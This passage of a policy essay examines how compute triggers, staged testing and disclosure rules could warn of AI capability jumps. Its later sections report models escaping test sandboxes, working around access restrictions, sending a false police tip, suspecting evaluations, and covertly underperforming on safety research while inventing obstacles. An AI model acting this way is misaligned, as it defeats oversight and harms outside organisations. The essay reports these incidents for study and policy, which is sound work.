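Company triggers can also miss newcomers. A startup may have no revenue when it trains its first strong model, and it may not need to spend much if it learns from another company's model. *California SB 53* (2025), ETO AGORA's copy of the law, acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A trigger based on research spending would probably catch a serious newcomer sooner than one based on revenue, since a company has to pay for chips and staff before it has anything to sell.

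Using both triggers would cover more than either alone. Developers above a spending threshold would report all of their significant models, and other developers would report any run above a compute threshold. A surprise could then come only from a developer below the spending threshold, using a run below the compute threshold. That is possible, but much less likely than another frontier model from Anthropic or OpenAI that used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

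The size of a run would still be worth reporting under this arrangement. If a company that usually trains with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations plans a run of 10<sup>27</sup>, officials have good reason to expect new capabilities. The number is most informative when compared with the same developer's earlier runs and their results, because methods vary less between one developer's successive models than between companies. Kaplan describes a similar limit for loss. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not the loss values, as oaoage explains.

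Developers could also report loss, but they can measure it only once training is under way, and they can manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in real text. They expect competent auditors to catch such an obvious trick, but worry about subtler ones. A company has less reason to manipulate its loss if it only has to report the figure than if a high loss would let it avoid a limit.

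## Testing models in stages

A compute or spending threshold only identifies which models officials should look at, and someone still has to test them to learn what they can do. Staged evaluation, the closest thing AI has to the phases of clinical drug trials, means testing a model's capabilities at fixed points before, during and after training, with consequences attached to the results.

| Stage | What the developer can test | Nearest drug counterpart |
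|---|---|---|
| Before the training run | Smaller models built the same way | Laboratory and animal studies |
| During training | Snapshots of the unfinished model | Interim looks at trial data |
| Before internal use | Whether staff can use the model safely | Phase 1 |
| Before release | Full range of abilities, and the safeguards | Phases 2 and 3, then FDA review |
| After release | The same model with better tools | Phase 4 |

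AI testing only loosely resembles drug trials, partly because strong results have opposite effects. A drug advances when its trial goes well, and most drugs drop out. AI tests that have consequences for a model mostly measure dangerous abilities, so a strong result can delay the model, though it seldom ends the project. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with very strong hacking abilities in 2026 after adding safeguards. Because so few models drop out, forecasters learn little from knowing which stage a model has reached and need to know how it scored.

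The stages are also much shorter than those of clinical trials. Anthropic delayed internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours of checks, while a phase 3 trial typically takes years.

### What triggers a test

Company policies usually specify when models must be tested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing during training and before and after deployment, along with conditions for halting development. Early policies tied tests to the amount of training. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency), and also every three months. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

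Testing at set multiples of computation leaves long gaps within a single run. If a run uses computation at a steady rate for 100 days, tests at each fourfold increase fall on about day 6, day 25 and day 100. A model could gain most of its abilities between day 25 and day 100 without triggering a test, and the three-month rule might not help.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its requirements on a model's abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as "Critical".

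According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sets performance levels in advance to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. These levels resemble a drug trial's primary outcome, but the scores only inform a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert opinion and outside tests. A drug company can't use such evidence to override a failed primary outcome. OpenAI can use this flexibility to be cautious, and it reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But a company under commercial pressure could also use it to explain away a bad result. Outsiders would struggle to tell which way a company had used it, because no public registry records the chosen levels before testing starts.

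One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Such a trigger can come before any test, which makes it attractive for early warning, but it depends on a forecast that only the company can make.

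The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice calls for lighter tests at points developers define themselves, such as a set amount of training compute or a widening of access, and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. The code also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. Neither the AI Act's compute notice nor any drug registry requires such a forecast of capability. Developers send the forecast to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

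Governments test some models too, mostly by agreement. Britain set up its AI Security Institute without statutory powers, so the institute needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the company decides what to do about the findings. The American agreements of 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI worked similarly. The European Commission has more power under the AI Act, because it can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Even so, a European developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, whereas a drug company has to wait for the FDA's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before deployment.

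Outside safety testing often finishes after a company has already deployed a model internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its outside tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another said it had completed the outside tests for hacking and scheming before that point, but not all of its other outside tests. OpenAI has since begun placing outside testers inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups.

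Evaluators with deep access to a company may still not get a clear answer. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR reports that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### OpenAI's reviews and the September pause

OpenAI tightened its testing stages after its tests and barriers failed several times in 2026. In July its models broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that month, describes a less dramatic failure. A small number of staff were using a model trained for long tasks when it went wrong in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

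In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on an upcoming model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company also considered its original safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack by themselves.

A broader pause followed on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own, exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and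 OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Documents written at this point could be valuable for early warning, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss barely changes.

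In November OpenAI set out the full system. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. During research the model stays in a sealed environment. Before staff can use it outside that environment, testers check whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. One method is to replay records of earlier work in Codex, the company's coding product, to see how the new model behaves. Once staff have access, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Release requires more tests and a system card, and the most capable models also go to outside testers.

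These reviews give less warning at the middle stage, before staff use, because the tests there focus on whether the model will behave and reveal less about what it can do. Staff might start using a well-behaved model that had become much better at hacking with no public sign of the change, unless OpenAI chose to announce it, as it did with Astra.

OpenAI's board has some influence over the outcome. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring, Zico Kolter testified in a lawsuit that the board's safety and security committee, which he chairs, had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. A drug trial has its own safety monitors too, but the FDA can also stop the trial against the drug company's wishes, whereas OpenAI paused its own training and decided when to resume.

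OpenAI now wants its competitors to face similar reviews. Under its proposal, every leading developer would have to show adequate safeguards at a series of shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass.

### Predicting a model before it exists

The best-known forecast from small runs concerned GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI recorded that forecast before training ended and used only information from before the run, much as a drug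 company registers a primary outcome. If *C* is the training compute, and α and *k* are constants fitted to the small models, the curve was:

average of −log(success rate) = α / *C*<sup>*k*</sup>

The method uses the logarithm of the small models' success rate, which is undefined if they never succeed. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems, and it sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Because the hardest problems were left out, the test couldn't show whether the method can predict a new ability.

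The report also includes a test, "hindsight neglect", on which extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which today's models score no better than chance. They fine-tuned small models on examples of a task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it would without fine-tuning. With more examples, it appeared in weaker models still. They varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to estimate how strong a model would need to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. They checked the method on four standard tests that larger models could already do. In some cases, it correctly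 predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the compute.

A fourfold increase is small, because if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers gain that much in about 15 months without larger training runs. The method also needs examples of the task, so nobody can use it to find an ability they haven't thought of. Still, small models are a better guide to large ones than mice are to people, because a developer can build them with the same design and data. In 2025, Krajewski and colleagues found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a power law, which suggests that the forecast of GPT-4's coding ability wasn't a fluke.

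More recent work tries to predict how a finished model will behave after launch. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that estimates a new model's behaviour from records of earlier use. AI Brief (2026) reports that the company analysed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, and that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. So if OpenAI predicted that something would happen 100 times in a million conversations, the true figure would fall between 67 and 150 about half the time. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. But people ask a stronger model to do new things, and records of conversations with weaker models can't include those requests.

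### METR's time horizon

Forecasters also need a scale that works for weak and strong models alike. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task in a large collection. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has this form:

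chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *b*. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With *b* = 1, chosen for simplicity, a 27-hour horizon would mean:

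| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 6.75 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 108 hours | 20% |

A manager who wants to hand over work and stop checking it should look at the top row. A bank's security staff should worry about the bottom row, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

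Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that they now double about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, since some of those times are guesses for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by a little over four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

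METR chose most of its tasks because a computer can check the answers, which may make the models look more capable than they are. Its November update added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

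In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares the METR trend with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal AI use. Extrapolating the trend gives leading models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

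Some of this gap probably comes from how the comparison was made. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from another capability index rather than a METR measurement. Staff may also give a model vague or impossible jobs, while a benchmark includes only tasks with an answer. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of more than a hundred, so the horizon is a poor guide to how much ordinary work a model can take over. It is more relevant to breaking into software, where the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

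### How the forecasters did

The best evidence that a gain was a capability jump comes from earlier forecasts. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

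Todd included himself. He had been more bullish than most and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. A gain so large that even someone expecting fast progress did not predict it fits the definition of a capability jump well.

The forecasts were wrong about revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. Company leaders may have done best because they had seen unreleased models. But they also have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and optimists will look well informed when progress is rapid. Todd's scores are consistent with both explanations.

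A forecaster can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Seven weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, much closer to her first forecast. But METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so her second guess might still have been right for the original ones. Drug forecasters rarely have to deal with such a change in the measure, because the meaning of approval changes little over the course of a forecast.

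### Weak prompts and tools

A model's score depends on the instructions, software tools and computing time that testers give it. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. The gap can be large. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Testers would learn little about what such a team could do from testing a single agent.

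Testing a model without the best tools is like testing a drug at too low a dose. Biogen partly blamed low dosing for the first negative result on aducanumab, since more of the later patients had received the high dose. But the human body limits how far a doctor can raise a dose, and the label states the dose that the trials supported. Users can keep finding better tools for a model for years, and nobody knows in advance how capable those tools will make it. Retesting after release therefore has no close equivalent in drug trials, because in phase 4, researchers mostly monitor how patients respond to the approved dose.

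Testing a model at full strength can also be dangerous. OpenAI explains that, in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Testers who remove safeguards to avoid underestimating a model need a barrier that the model can't break.

### Saturated benchmarks

A test can't show how much better models have become once they can solve nearly everything in it. If one model gets 97 of 100 questions right and another gets 99, the second model's true error rate may be a third of the first's, or the difference may be due to chance.

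METR had this problem in early 2026. In January it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Weeks later, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the collection's 19 software tasks that take more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Because it failed so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote that it was really hard to tell different levels of ability apart in that range. FrontierMath, at 94%, probably now has the same problem.

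Drug researchers call this a ceiling effect. If everyone in a depression trial starts with mild symptoms, even an excellent drug has little room to improve their scores. A drug company can fix that by recruiting sicker patients. METR has to invent harder tasks and then measure how long they take by paying skilled people to spend days on them, while the models keep improving.

### Models that suspect a test

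The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

Suppose that a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it does not suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, only 40 of every 1,000 tests can reveal misbehaviour, and testers should expect to see two cases. They would measure a rate of 0.2%, a twenty-fifth of the rate in real use, and would have a 13% chance of seeing no cases at all. This assumes that the model is never suspicious in real use. If it suspected a test just as often in real use, the measured rate would be correct.

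A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly threatens tests of behaviour, but a model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, so METR still relied partly on the developer's word.

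People in drug trials also behave differently when they know they are being studied, and those who guess that they have the real drug may report feeling better. Researchers handle this by giving the comparison group an identical-looking placebo. This works because beliefs about the treatment can influence the patient but not the drug. In an AI evaluation, the model is what is being tested, so testers have to hide the test from the model itself. Deployment Simulation partly does this by using material from real conversations, and AI Brief reports that it made models less likely to recognise an evaluation.

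### Uneven effort

A model may also work less hard on some tasks without any sign that it has noticed a test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Anyone who saw only the safety results would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

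The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it could reasonably have refused some of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Astra also holds back in tests of hacking or biology. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so comparing the two on safety tasks would have understated the progress from Sol to Astra.

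A model that makes little effort in a test resembles a patient in a drug trial who doesn't take the pills. Researchers usually count all patients in the group they were assigned to, which makes the drug look weaker than it is in people who take it. That result is still useful because many patients will also skip pills after approval. An AI test score lowered by weak effort isn't useful in this way, because the same model may work at full strength for a user who describes the job differently. Testers can at least copy OpenAI's method of giving a model the same hacking task twice, once as a safety test and once as routine work for a client, and recording the higher score.

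## How much lead time disclosure could give

A test result is useful as a warning only if people receive it while they can still act on it. After a drug enters phase 2, observers can typically expect about 80 months of trials before the company applies for approval. Frontier models, by contrast, go from the first day of training to release within months. Outsiders can't say exactly how many, because developers rarely publish the start and end dates of training runs.

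### How long training and internal use last

Most of the public dates come from late in a model's development.

| Model | Earliest dated step | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version in a hacking test, January 2026 | February 2026 | Weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use began, 24 February 2026 | 7 April, to selected partners | 6 weeks |
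| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI disclosed its hacking ability, 18 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 16 days |

The rows start from different events, so they give only a rough idea of lead time. Opus 4.6 and Astra must both have existed for some time before the dates shown. Still, companies now replace their models quickly. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 came out only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI spent much longer than that testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it.

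Internal use can also last longer when a model is dangerous. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for fifteen weeks when the company offered a model of that class to everyone. If the leading companies stop releasing their strongest models, they will continue to use them internally with no public release to follow.

Estimates of how long a model trained are mostly guesswork. One outside estimate put Mythos at 10<sup>27</sup> operations by assuming that it trained for three months. At that rate, the same chips would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the usual American threshold, in about nine days. If a rule gave developers two weeks to report after crossing that threshold, such a run would be over before the report was due.

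Rapid progress also discourages long runs. A developer that starts training commits itself to its current chips and methods, while a rival that waits can use better ones but has fewer days left to train. Suppose that the developer wants the strongest possible model by a fixed date, and that improvements multiply what a day of training achieves by *G* each year. The best compromise is then:

best run length = 1 / ln(*G*) years

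Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold combined gain. If the extra computation comes from more and better chips, the best length for a training run is about five and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, the yearly gain would be 81-fold and the best length would be less than three months. Developers don't follow this calculation exactly, since they can change methods partway through a run or continue training an older model. But faster progress probably means shorter runs, so a report filed on the first day of a run would give less notice.

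### One model and four possible notices

In a hypothetical case, a company starts training a model in month 0, its staff begin using it in month 6, and the company releases it in month 8.

| When outsiders get notice | Month | Lead time to internal use | Lead time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before training | −6 | 12 months | 14 months |
| At the start of training | 0 | 6 months | 8 months |
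| Two weeks after the run crosses a threshold in month 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 months | 4.5 months |
| At release | 8 | −2 months | None |

Even the earliest notice comes only 14 months before release, about a sixth of the 80 months for a drug entering phase 2. Notice at release comes two months after staff began using the model. The real figures could easily be smaller. For example, if Mythos trained for the three months before internal use began, a report on the first day of training would have given three months' notice of internal use instead of six.

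Notice that depends on crossing a threshold comes earliest for the largest runs. If a developer trains at a steady rate:

time until crossing = run length × (threshold / final size of the run)

The hypothetical run crosses the threshold halfway through, so its final size is twice the threshold. A six-month run ten times the threshold would cross it after about 18 days, and the notice would still come almost five months before internal use. Delays are longest for models that only just exceed the threshold.

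Earlier notice also contains less information. Six months before training, a developer can report its plans and computing budget, both of which may change. By month 3.5 of training, it could add test scores from the unfinished model. A bank that needs to know whether the model can break into its software might prefer those scores to learning nine and a half months earlier only that a large run was planned.

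Months also need converting into capability, because the frontier moves while people prepare. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, the best time horizon grows over *m* months by:

growth = 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup>

That is a factor of about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in twelve. Starting from 27 hours, the best public models would reach 48 hours after three months, 86 after six and 272 after a year, or nearly seven working weeks. A government given twelve months' notice would therefore need to prepare for models much more capable than those it could see on the day of the notice.

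Until recently, time horizons grew much less over the same notice period. In METR's original trend they doubled every seven months, which meant 1.8-fold growth in six months. The same growth now takes three months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of models from 2024 and 2025, had already found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, though it cautions that this could be an artefact of METR's choice of coding tasks. Small errors in the doubling time matter most for the longest notice periods. Over 14 months, a doubling time of 3 months gives 25-fold growth, while 4.5 months gives less than ninefold.

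### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These conversions assume that the pace stays the same, and the best evidence that it may not comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

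METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

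Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look too big, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The public evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that progress sped up, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

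METR had stronger evidence that it could not publish. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but Anthropic decided what to redact, and removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Forecasts for a future model would have been especially useful to anyone preparing for it.

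Compute reports can also miss an acceleration in AI progress that has other causes. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A complete register of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have shown compute growing at its usual rate, even as the company's progress roughly doubled in speed.

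Watching releases would have helped only a little more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks adding recent internal models rules this out, and it raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which suggests that the acceleration surprised even people who study it closely.

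In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier risk report from Anthropic for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic would meet its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without such help. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

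*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements through three versions of its stock market listing prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold. The prospectus does not identify the future models behind that judgement, or estimate how much acceleration they will bring and when.

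The warning may have come late. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version's figures, so close to two that small changes in the method could decide the matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. If they had, the public learned almost four months later, and time horizons would have roughly doubled in between.

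The effect on researchers is probably much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from how capability grows:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

These are growth rates of logarithms, so they add. In the policy's example, computation and efficiency each supply half of the growth. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers find these improvements by combining their own work with experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally:

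rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

In a simple model, improving efficiency three times as fast with the same compute for experiments takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This similar figure only weakly supports the estimate, because METR previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and the simple model could also be wrong.

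If the figure is near ten, a company could do about twenty months of ordinary research labour during the hypothetical's two months of internal use. It would make less than twenty months of progress, because its researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, but it could get far enough to start training a stronger model before outsiders had heard of the first one.

### Harm before release

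A model can affect the world before release in ways other than speeding up research. In an essay criticising the emphasis on pre-release testing, METR points out that thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended. A company can end internal use if something goes wrong, but it remains exposed to theft for as long as it keeps the model's weights. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

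Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a clear case of harm before release. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system during a hacking test. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the internet. The company released Opus 4.6 in February and found the incident only in August, while assembling records to share with METR. It published its account on 9 September, about seven months after the release.

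Anthropic had already searched roughly 141,000 records for incidents of this kind and found three others, but those records didn't include the January test. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A developer that has to search that many records to learn what its models have done can't promise officials prompt notice, whatever deadline the law sets.

The company reported a milder set of cases in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

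- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or a fee that protected some data;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

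Some of this evidence is about models that had already been released. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. That model had been on sale for months, so notice of its training run would have made no difference. The police marked the tip as spam and objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. This case is better evidence that a developer's own tests can affect people outside the company than that new abilities cause such incidents.

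### What a government could do in the time

Two and a half months' notice before a model's internal use is enough time to repair some software. When Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners on 7 April, they had nine weeks to look for flaws before a model of the same class went on general sale. A government with similar notice could tell its agencies to install overdue security updates and ask banks and hospitals to do the same. Officials wouldn't need to know much about the new model's abilities, because these updates are worth installing even if it turns out to be ordinary. Fixing flaws that nobody has found yet is harder and might require access to the new model.

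The same period would also cover one careful outside assessment, since METR took eleven weeks to study Anthropic, but it would leave little time to build new tests. With six months' notice, testers would need tasks hard enough for a model with a time horizon of perhaps 86 hours. Each task would take a skilled person more than two weeks. Testers could manage this if they started on the day of the notice and already had the staff.

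Judging by recent attempts, passing a law takes longer than any notice period in the table. Nearly fifteen months after the executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department had not finished its rule on reporting training runs. In California, about fifteen months passed between the governor's veto of SB 1047 and the day its successor took effect. The FRONTIER Act has been before Congress since July. At the current pace, time horizons would grow about eighteenfold in fifteen months.

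Officials who already have legal powers could act on much shorter notice. If the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model were in force and a notice arrived in month 3.5, the government could have outside testers examine the unfinished model and still decide before month 6 whether to let staff use it.

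## What a disclosure rule built for warning would need

Most reports that developers must now file arrive too late or contain too little to warn anyone of a capability jump. Researchers and campaigners have already proposed most parts of a better rule, and the history of drug trials shows what can go wrong without them.

The proposal closest in name to a drug registry is the least useful for early warning. Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* calls for an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", where organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. These assessments might reveal that a chatbot makes lonely people more anxious, but the process would start with a finished product, and a government that wants notice of a capability jump needs to know about the training run.

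### Notice of a planned run

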